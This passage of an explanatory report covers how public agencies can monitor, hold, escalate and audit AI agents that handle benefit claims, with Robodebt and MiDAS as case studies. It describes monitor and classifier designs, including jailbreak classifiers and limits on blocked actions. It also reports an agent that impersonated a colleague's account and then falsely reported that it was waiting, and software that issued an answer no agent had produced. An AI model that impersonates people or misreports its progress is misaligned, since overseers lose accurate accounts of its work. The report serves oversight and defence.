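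The department ranked its alerts by how likely they were to change an award, ignoring how far the person's pay exceeded the limit. Even by that measure, the ranking may not have worked. Staff processed 76% of alerts in 2024–25, up from about half, yet the share that revealed an overpayment stayed much the same. If the ranking had worked, that share should have fallen, because the extra alerts would have been the ones less likely to reveal an overpayment. Sayce concluded that prompt processing would have given carers the chance to avoid the debts, and the government has since funded the department to review every new alert. An agency that introduces a detector for its agents should budget for reviewers at the same time and rank alarms by how much harm a delay would do to the person.

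### Five responses, from a retry to manual work

The mildest response is to let the agent try again. In Dubey's best variant, rolling a run back and repeating it corrected 45% of wrong answers. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also learns from earlier recoveries. It monitors the agent's last five steps. If the agent requests an action in an invalid form, Sentry prompts it to correct the request. If the agent is looping, or its reasoning doesn't match its observations, Sentry diagnoses the problem and gives the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. After ten more steps, Sentry checks whether the agent has recovered and stores a new lesson only if it has.

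By its own assessment, Sentry resolved 81.7% of 939 failures. The rate was 92.6% for invalid actions, 70.2% for faulty reasoning and 64.0% for loops and stalls. In a better test, the researchers took 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice on a loop or a reasoning problem and continued each run twice from the same state, with and without the advice. Agents recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without, so about a third would have recovered anyway. The final score was better with the advice in 74 of the 200 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

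When Sentry intervened without checking that the agent needed help, the agent's average score on an online shopping task was 0.136, compared with 0.170 without any help. False alarms can therefore make an agent's work worse as well as waste staff time.

Sentry improved agents' performance but did not make them reliable. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the share of checks passed rose from 25.6% to 38.5%. Across all four benchmarks, Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The main tests used a small model with 9 billion parameters as agent, detector and judge of recovery. Human annotators agreed with 81.8% of its recovery judgements, but "recovered" means only that the agent has stopped failing in the way Sentry noticed. A benefits office would have to record in the trace which lessons the agent received, since otherwise two similar claimants could be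 treated differently and nobody could find out why.

Retrying a request is dangerous once money has moved. Payment systems usually recognise a repeated request by its reference number and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a language model writes its request afresh each time, so a reference derived from the request may change on a retry, and the system may pay twice. The office can prevent this by having ordinary software build the reference from the case number and the payment period, which stay the same however the model words its request.

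The next response is to hold the action. The agent's work stays as it is, but the case system doesn't apply the new award and the print service doesn't send the letter. This is the natural response when the tenant's new income is four times the figure in the tax record. A hold takes little effort, but while holding a reduction leaves the tenant with her current benefit, holding a new award leaves someone else without money for the rent. Each hold therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. The Carer's Allowance alerts had such a rule, which was to delete them when the deadline passed.

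If the agent can't resolve the problem, the alarm should go to a caseworker who knows the benefit and is authorised to decide that kind of case, because the question is often whether the agent made a defensible judgement. The caseworker needs to see the reason for the alarm, the document and the agent's reading of it side by side. In the tenant's case, showing "Pay for the month" from the document next to the agent's reading, "weekly", would cut the review to far less than 12 minutes.

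Suspending the agent is appropriate when the problem is likely to affect more than one case. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a simple version of this. A second model checks its actions and blocks the risky ones, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A benefits office would also need to cancel the agent's credentials, stop its queued letters and payments, and list the cases it has left half finished, such as one where the award has changed but the tenant doesn't know.

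Stopping an agent abruptly can produce a wrong decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports 58 runs of one system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the coordinating agent and the run crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then issued a "final answer" that no agent had produced. If an agent handling a housing case crashes, the software should mark the case as undecided and leave the award unchanged.

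The last resort is to return the service to manual work. If each of the 10,000 daily cases took a caseworker half an hour, this would require 5,000 hours a day, or more than 650 people. An agency that introduced agents because it had lost its staff, as Rojas described at the US Department of Agriculture, will not have that many caseworkers. It could still decide in advance which work must continue, probably new claims from people with no other income, and let routine reviews wait. Some caseworkers also need to keep handling whole cases in normal times, or they will forget how. Software can safely escalate by itself from a retry to a hold to a suspension, but a named official should decide when to restart a suspended agent.

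### Letters and payments that have already gone out

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wiping the agent's memory and starting again would have cleared up its confusion but left the account with the wrong name.

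A benefits office can easily discard a draft letter, and it can restore the old income figure if its case system keeps a version history. But it can't undo a letter that a tenant has already read, and she may have borrowed money or told her landlord that she is moving out. The office then needs a correcting act, a new official decision that withdraws the old one. The office should tell the tenant what went wrong, restore the benefit from the date of the cut, cancel any debt and inform other bodies that used the wrong income. If the error was in her favour, asking for the money back is a further decision that she can contest.

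Correcting mistaken actions can be slow, and there can be very many to correct. After Sayce's review, DWP began reassessing Carer's Allowance overpayments from April 2015 to September 2025, and it will reduce the debts of the people affected or refund them. Unclear guidance on how to treat earnings had caused the overpayments. An agent working from faulty instructions would create the same kind of backlog much faster.

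A delay is often the easiest protection to add. If the print service releases the agent's letters the next morning, the office can withdraw them overnight, which gives slower checks time to finish. The office can also hold back payments that go out in a daily batch. The claimant waits a day longer, which matters little for most letters but a lot for an emergency payment.

### Matching the response to the agent

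In September 2025 the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposed three factors for deciding how much protection an agent needs. *Stakes* are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct or undo its actions. *Affordances* are what its design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools or remembering earlier sessions. Agents with more affordances tend to fail in subtler ways, or in ways that spread from step to step.

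The table applies the factors to three agents. The first two resemble systems in the German pilots, and the third is the invented housing agent.

| Agent | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes minutes from a recording | Low for a routine meeting | High until someone circulates the minutes | One fixed task | Retry, then leave the draft to the person who checks it |
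| Checks applications and requests missing documents | High, since it reads personal and financial data | Low once a letter goes out | Fixed workflow | Hold the letter, with a caseworker's decision the same day |
| Reviews housing benefit | High | Low once a letter or payment goes out | Chooses its own tools and steps | Hold the award and the letter, pass the case to a caseworker, suspend the agent if alarms recur |

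The factors are useful for a first sorting, but the categories are coarse. The Partnership's examples of low stakes include summarising content, which is reasonable for a budget meeting but not for a conference about whether to take a child into care. Sending any communication counts as irreversible, whether it is an appointment reminder or a notice that ends someone's benefit. The second agent can cause harm even though it decides nothing. If it overlooks a document and treats an application as incomplete, a family may wait weeks for money.

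An office would do better to apply the factors to each action than to the agent as a whole. The housing agent's tax query changes nothing and can go ahead without delay. Raising an award by mistake costs the public money, and cutting one may mean the tenant loses her home. An office that rates the whole agent as high risk will either slow down thousands of harmless queries or, more likely, loosen the controls on everything.

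### Tiered monitoring and its costs

The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. In Dubey's analysis, having a second model judge every step costs more than the agent itself. Tiered monitoring saves money by applying a cheap check to everything and a thorough one only to what the cheap check flags. The average cost per case is the cost of the cheap check plus the flagged share times the cost of the thorough one.

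Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this approach and cite Anthropic's safeguards against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, for instance with chemical weapons. The first version ran separate classifiers on the user's prompts and the model's answers, which required 23.7% more computing. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a two-stage replacement. A simple probe screens every exchange using numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. A stronger classifier then judges each flagged question and answer together.

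Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation fell to about 1%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage because flagged exchanges go to the second stage, and the user notices nothing unless that stage flags them too.

A benefits agency could use the same design to save its caseworkers time. Suppose a second, more thorough check was run on the 1,100 daily alarms, and it kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones. Caseworkers would receive 108 real alarms and 98 false ones, and their review time would fall from 220 hours to 41. These rates are invented, and they would be worse in practice if both checks tended to be wrong about the same cases.

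The 1% figure may not apply to public services. An agency that rents a model over the internet usually can't read the model's internal numbers, so it would need another check that takes little computation, such as the rules and statistical monitors described earlier. Also, Anthropic's probe detects dangerous subjects, which is a different problem from detecting a misread payslip.

*Exstill* (2026) notes that a tiered system can't recover what its first stage misses, because the thorough check is run only on flagged cases. It would not catch the 80 failures that the agency's detector missed. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss in a system that finds pop-ups covering web pages. When a lightweight screen halved the number of pages going to the stronger model, it discarded about a third of the real pop-ups. The paper recommends running the stronger model on every page wherever a miss would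 corrupt later work unnoticed. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI has accepted a similar trade-off for its Astra model, using significant computing power to monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

Public services can avoid part of the problem by sending some cases to the thorough check whatever the cheap check finds. A second model could review every reduction or refusal just before the letter is sent, and the cheap check would only decide which other cases that model also reviews. One model call per reduction costs little compared with 12 minutes of a caseworker's time.

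### Reviewers who approve by habit

All of this relies on caseworkers properly checking what they receive. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before each risky action, and they approved 97% of the requests, most of which were probably safe. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

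Anthropic was about to make the automated check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the same conditions applied throughout. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wrong suggestions from a chatbot can mislead caseworkers too. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a randomised experiment with caseworkers at non-profit organisations who help people with programmes such as food stamps. Good suggestions raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but wrong ones cut it by two-thirds on easy questions. Many caseworkers must have given up a correct answer they would have reached alone.

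Reviewers at least expect a problem when they receive an alarm, which they don't when they receive a routine request for approval. But a caseworker who finds nothing wrong in nine alarms out of ten will learn to dismiss the real one too. Security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, routinely miss important ones, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. If caseworkers recognised only half of the 120 real alarms, the agency would stop 60 of its 200 daily failures, a true detection rate of 30%.

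Asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions seems to help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. For the housing agent, one decision about the whole change to an award would be better than five approvals of individual steps. The office could also ask the caseworker to enter the wage and pay period from the payslip before she sees the agent's figures. This takes perhaps a minute and prevents her from simply agreeing with them. The office could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting a few known ones among the alarms, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. It should use the results to adjust reviewers' workload, since staff who fear a trap may start rejecting everything.

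### Restricting agents instead of watching them

An agency facing false alarms and inattentive reviewers might prefer to limit what agents can do so that it can watch them less closely. It could run them in a *sandbox*, an environment with no access to outside systems, or give them only a few harmless tools. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter, but reply that these limits "assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted.

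Restriction is more useful than that reply suggests. To take away the housing agent's access to payments, the office has to foresee that a wrong payment would be harmful, but not the misread payslip, garbled scan or malicious instruction that might cause one. Monitoring is also less reliable than the reply suggests, because many detectors work from rules or examples of past failures and are themselves poor at catching new ones.

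Restriction removes the agent's usefulness along with the danger, which is the better argument against relying on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. A housing agent that can't change an award has to hand every case to a caseworker, as in the German pilots, so the office again relies on people who may approve by habit. If the agent can change awards, it can enter a wrong income without exceeding its permissions.

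Restriction works best for acts that the office can't undo and rarely needs the agent to perform. The agent has no reason to delete a case file, so it shouldn't be able to. It could be allowed to propose any change but not to end an award itself or cut one by more than a quarter, and the daily ceiling on total reductions would limit the damage from smaller cuts. The office still needs detectors within those limits, because the agent could wrongly cut an award by a tenth, which may leave a tenant short of the rent.

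## Finding faults that no single case reveals

Detectors and caseworkers check one run at a time, and a run can pass every check while the service as a whole is unlawful or unfair. The agent may apply a wrong rule to everyone. If the housing agent always multiplies one month's pay by 12, its arithmetic is right each time, but a hotel worker employed only from May to September appears to earn a full year's wage. The agent's behaviour can also drift, for example if it reads sick notes slightly more strictly after the provider updates the model. Refusals may then rise from 8% to 9% without any one of them looking odd. Errors may also fall mostly on one group, such as tenants with foreign payslips, and barely change the overall error rate.

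### Outcomes by group

The simplest way to look for such faults is a dashboard that shows each week's outcomes for each group of claimants, such as the share of awards cut, the average size of a cut and the share of letters that nobody answered.

If the housing office completes 1,000 reviews a week and usually cuts 8% of awards, chance alone will move the weekly number of cuts between about 63 and 97, so a week with 110 should be investigated. A group with 50 reviews a week would normally have four cuts, but chance could easily produce anything from one to eight. The group's true rate could double without any single week standing out. The CUSUM rule, which adds up small excesses over time, also works on weekly counts and would detect a lasting rise sooner.

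A gap between groups is a reason to review some case files, but it does not prove an error. Seasonal workers, for example, may lose more awards because their incomes change more often. Equal rates can also mislead, since the agent might wrongly refuse some members of a group and wrongly accept others. An office that compares 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

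The office can form many useful groups from data it already holds, such as employer, pay frequency, payslip layout and model version. Grouping cases by ethnicity, religion or disability is harder, because many benefit files do not record them and privacy law often restricts their collection. An office might use postcode or surname as a stand-in, but this blurs the difference between groups. If the wrongful-denial rate is 4% in a group and 1% elsewhere, and only half the people selected by postcode belong to the group, the office will measure 2.5% for that group.

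A voluntary survey of a random sample would be more accurate, but some people will decline to answer, and those with the most to complain about may distrust the housing office too much to take part. A national statistics office could also link the decisions to its own data and return only totals for each group, so that the housing office never learns anyone's ethnicity.

### Human-decided samples and replayed cases

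A dashboard shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they are right. To find out, the office could send a random 2% of its reviews, about 1,000 a year, to caseworkers who decide them without seeing the agent's answer. The agent decides the same cases, but its answers have no effect. A senior official then settles the disagreements. The sample has to be random because a comparison based only on difficult cases would not describe the office's ordinary work. Deciding these cases also keeps caseworkers in practice.

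A human-decided sample takes months to build up. To check an update faster, the office can replay a fixed set of perhaps 400 closed cases. It stores the documents and the other systems' replies as they stood at the time, and has experienced staff agree on the right answers. It then runs the agent on all 400 in a test system whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A weekly replay is also sensible, to catch unannounced updates.

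Staff should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version got 394 cases right and the new one gets 392. The new version may have corrected six old errors and made eight new ones. If all eight concern sick pay, the office has found a fault that the totals would not show. Staff should also run each case several times, because a model's answers vary somewhat at random and they may otherwise blame the update for differences that arose by chance.

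A replay only compares the agent's answers with stored answers that somebody chose. If the office's lawyers have misread the statute, the stored answers contain the same mistake, and the agent will score well by repeating it. Caseworkers who follow the same wrong instruction will also agree with the agent. Replays and comparisons with caseworkers are good at finding drift, but neither is likely to expose a wrong rule that the whole office accepts.

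### Random and stratified audits

In an audit, someone rechecks finished decisions against the original documents. Auditors often draw cases at random, which gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but can easily miss a small group.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, and 500 come from a group in which the agent wrongly denies 4% of claims. The rate for everyone else is 1%. The agent therefore wrongly denies 20 claims in the group and 95 outside it, or 1.15% overall, which is close to the 1% rate outside the group. The agency can recheck 300 claims. It can draw them all at random or use a *stratified* audit, which takes a set number from each group.

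| | 300 at random | 150 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the small group | about 15 | 150 |
| Expected errors in the small group | 0.6 | 6 |
| Chance of finding no error there | 55% | 0.2% |
| Expected errors among everyone else | 2.85 | 1.5 |

The random audit will probably find no errors in the small group, while the stratified audit will almost certainly find some, although six errors in 150 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 8.5%. The agency also has to weight the results before it reports an overall rate. Adding the errors together without weighting would give 7.5 in 300, or 2.5%, more than double the true figure.

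The agency can find even more wrongful denials by auditing only denied claims. If it denies 20% of claims in both groups, the small group has 100 denials, of which 20 are wrong. Auditors could recheck all 100, find every error, and still have time for 200 of the large group's 1,900 denials. They would need a separate sample of approvals to find people who received money they were not entitled to.

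At half an hour a case, rechecking 300 claims takes 150 hours, or 20 working days, which an agency of any size can manage. It is harder to know which groups to sample. An agency that has never thought of foreign payslips as a category will not choose to sample 150 of them, so some of the audit should remain random.

### Complaints and overturned appeals

Claimants know their own circumstances, so they find errors that auditors miss. An office learns the most from their complaints if it records the reason for each one in fixed categories, along with the ID of the agent run. It can then count complaints by employer or model version.

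The reasons appeals succeed are more informative than the success rate. If five rulings reject the same rule, they are evidence about every case in which the agent applied it. The success rate is harder to generalise from because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If a tribunal overturns 40% of the decisions it hears, it does not follow that 40% of all decisions are wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies use the results of tribunal appeals. It recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on the number of open cases, the time they take, significant rulings, and the rates at which appeals succeed, settle or are withdrawn. Only Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, already tracked all of these consistently. None of the four emphasised analysing settled appeals. This is a serious gap at Services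 Australia, the welfare agency, where 81% of second-stage appeals settle if the agency has representation. An agency that concedes before the hearing corrects one claimant's case but avoids a ruling that might affect thousands of others. Agencies would be wise to count each concession as an overturned decision until someone shows otherwise.

Appeals are also slow. Services Australia's tribunal cases took a median of 16 weeks from lodgement to resolution in 2023–24. In that time, the housing office would complete another 16,000 reviews, all of which could have the same fault.

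People who never appeal are a bigger problem, because they can make an unfair service look fair. In the audit example, suppose that 20% of wrongly denied people outside the small group appeal, but only 5% of those inside it do, perhaps because fewer of them read the agency's language well. Then 19 of the 95 people wrongly denied outside the group appeal, and one of the 20 inside it. The group makes 5% of the claims and 5% of the justified appeals, so the appeal figures look balanced even though the group's error rate is four times as high. The agency therefore has to run audits whether or not anyone complains.

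### Robodebt

Two scandals involving automated systems show how these methods might have fared. Both systems followed fixed rules that people had written, and both predate today's AI agents by years.

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to find people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. The system took a person's pay from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of a period, often a whole year, and compared the average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher than the declared income and the person did not explain the difference, the department demanded repayment.

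A student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stop work and claim benefits for the other 16. She truthfully declares no income while on benefits. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her A$13,000 comes to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$8,000 while on benefits. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so she may owe nothing.

A check of Robodebt's arithmetic would have found no errors. The comparison with tax records, which would have protected the housing tenant, caused Robodebt's error because the department treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt. In earlier years, officers had treated a discrepancy as a reason to review the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies, mostly without staff, according to the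 royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The errors were concentrated among people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that people outside standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have stable earnings. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A test on people with steady jobs would have found few errors, because their average pay is their actual pay. Grouping the debts by how much people's declared income varied would probably have exposed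 the fault without requiring any sensitive data.

The department and its ministers also received plenty of warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services questioned whether averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | The department launched the online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
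| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers reported wrong debts, and the main welfare association wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme, and the department paused it for repairs, then resumed |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department corrected the individual cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
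| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged pay alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The department should have stopped the launch on the pilot figure alone. If 60% of people do not respond, and the system treats silence as agreement with the average, most debts will be based on the average. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The department could also have tested the method on its old manual reviews, where officers had already gathered better evidence of people's earnings.

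Appeals signalled the fault, but the department did not use them. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, told parliament that the royal commission had counted 424 tribunal cases against averaging (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). That is about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The commission attributes the low number of appeals partly to the department's paperwork, which made it virtually impossible to work out what had happened.

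The department was legally required to take account of relevant rulings, and could have appealed any it disagreed with. Rulings at the tribunal's first tier stayed private. An appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews had never read an important 2017 ruling that robodebts were not legally enforceable. The tribunal issued about 13,000 decisions a year, too many for anyone to read them all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and setting up a system to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials.

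Outside scrutiny failed because it relied on the departments' own explanations. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one former official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in a different department in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

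An auditor therefore needs to be able to select cases and read legal advice directly. The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, technically and for fairness. According to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 progress update still listed important audit work as ongoing.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, around 2013. The software flagged discrepancies in claimants' records and sent out questionnaires. It then decided whether each person had committed fraud, and collected money by intercepting tax refunds and taking a share of wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). It made these decisions using logic trees, which are fixed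 sequences of questions and outcomes. Failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Failing to respond also counted against people under Robodebt, but under MiDAS it led to a finding of dishonesty as well as a debt.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review that became public in December 2016 found 93% of the computer's fraud determinations were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was also rechecking about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two figures come from separate reviews and should not be averaged, but either rate is far too high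 for accusations of fraud.

One person could have found this in a day, without sophisticated monitoring, by checking a random sample of the computer's decisions before the agency took anyone's wages. With an error rate of 93%, an auditor who checked ten decisions would expect about nine to be wrong, and even a sample of three would have only a 0.03% chance of containing no error.

State auditors issued at least five critical audits of the agency between 2011 and January 2017. The January 2017 audit dealt largely with other matters, such as how the agency pursued employers who had not paid. A more relevant audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then, the agency had said that employees would start double-checking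 the system's findings in the autumn of 2015, about two years after it began using the software.

The delay also affected who could seek compensation. In 2019 the state's supreme court limited a class action to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which shut out many people the agency had wronged earlier. The remaining claimants reached a settlement in 2022 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In a separate case in June 2023, a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, 2023).

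A later audit shows how useful a small sample can be. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the state's auditors examined 25 cases of misrepresentation and found that the agency had set the penalty wrongly, or not at all, in 84% of them (21 cases). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, so 25 cases were enough to conclude that the software was badly programmed. The auditors also found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time. Complaints would not have revealed this, because people rarely appeal against a penalty that is too small.

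### Whether better logs would have helped

A perfect trace of every Robodebt decision would have recorded the same averaging that government lawyers had questioned before the launch. The department knew its method, and by January 2017 it knew how many debts were based on it. The failures were in legal scrutiny and attention to warnings. In Michigan, too, the program included a rule that treated silence as fraud, and anyone who opened a few files could have seen the consequences.

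Better explanations would have been more help to the people affected. Robodebt's notices did not explain the calculation. If the student's letter had stated "we assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight", she could have seen the mistake at once. More people would probably have appealed if their notices had been this clear.

Records did matter after the Robodebt scheme ended. A class action over the scheme settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Most were memos, emails and legal advice, which a trace of an automated decision would not contain. They supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement with up to A$475 million in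 compensation. Advice on whether an agency's rule is lawful is therefore a more important record than a log of every tool call.

Logs are more important with AI agents because there may be no written rule for a lawyer to read. For example, the housing office's agent may start calculating a seasonal worker's yearly income as one month's pay times 12, even though nobody at the office decided that this was a fair measure. Staff would discover this only by searching across the agent's traces, and they can do that only if each trace records the method as a separate value, such as "one month × 12", next to the result. Staff could then count the cases and ask a lawyer whether the method is lawful.

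The office should decide beforehand what will happen if the answer is no, or if tribunals start rejecting the method. For example, after a second successful appeal on the same ground, the agent could stop making that kind of decision until a named official either accepts the rulings for all similar cases or appeals against them. Australia's Department of Human Services neither accepted such rulings for all similar cases nor appealed against them.

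## Reconstructing a decision for an appeal, an audit or an inquiry

In May the tenant in the invented case writes to the housing office. Her income is nowhere near 62,400, and she asks the office to withdraw its March letter and explain how it arrived at that figure. An official must now work back from the letter to the point where the decision went wrong, and give an answer that the tenant and a tribunal can use.

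### From the complaint to the deciding step

The official takes the case number from the letter and retrieves every run with that number. There may be several, for instance because a detector stopped the agent's first attempt and made it start again. The relevant run is the one that produced the letter the tenant received. The official can confirm which run that was by comparing the text in the trace with the copy in the case record and with the print service's log.

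The trace and the case record should also agree on the income and the new award. If the case record holds a different award, a caseworker or another program changed it after the agent had finished, and an account of the agent's run would explain the wrong decision. (The outside copies of the trace's hashes settle whether anybody has altered the trace itself.)

Next, the official traces the lower award back to the yearly income, and then to the monthly payment that the agent labelled weekly. To test whether this mistake decided the outcome, the official corrects the pay period, leaves everything else as it stood in March, and recalculates. The income falls to 14,400 and the old award stands. The test requires the benefit calculator and the March rules but not the language model, because every step after the misreading is arithmetic.

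Changing one fact at a time can mislead if the decision had two sufficient grounds. Suppose the agent had also wrongly recorded that the tenant had moved out. Correcting only her wage or only her address would still leave her without benefit, so neither error would seem to matter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines language models' explanations of denied requests, notes that when several reasons each suffice, no single one is necessary. The official therefore has to correct suspected errors together as well as separately.

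Finally, the official has to give the legal reasons for the decision, including the facts the office found, its evidence for them, the rule it applied and in which version, how the rule led to the result, and who answers for the decision. The official can take the facts and the evidence from the trace, but should not invent a legal basis in May that nobody considered in March. In this case, the official can simply say that the office is withdrawing the decision because it mistook a monthly wage for a weekly one.

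### How well software can find the step

The tenant's run has six entries, but others have dozens or hundreds, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

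The researchers then asked language models to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it by half until a single step remained. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably diagnosed from such logs. They collected 220 failed runs with the inputs and system settings included. A model that could search these full traces found the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and settings. Letting the model rerun parts of the system to test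 its diagnoses raised the figure only to 33%.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, gave the judging model better evidence. Their software derives rules from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. It checks each step against the rules that apply and lists every breach with the evidence for it. For example, when a shop's agent reported 11 available T-shirts, the software checked that number by counting the available T-shirts in the database's reply. The judging model then uses the list to choose the first failure from which the run did not recover. Microsoft announced in *Systematic debugging for AI agents* that it had released the software as open source, so an agency can try it on its own traces.

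*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, uses a model to map which later steps in a run used each earlier result. It then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, much as the housing official did by hand.

| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
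| Barke and colleagues, customer service | 39 | 66.7% | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues, cloud incidents | 42 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, planted errors | 300 (89 for agents) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The two highest figures are the least informative because the cloud-incident runs had a median of three steps, and a judge without AgentRx's evidence already found the right step 80.2% of the time. Barke and colleagues' figures also come from the configuration that did best on each set of runs, so an office that had to choose one in advance should expect slightly lower results.

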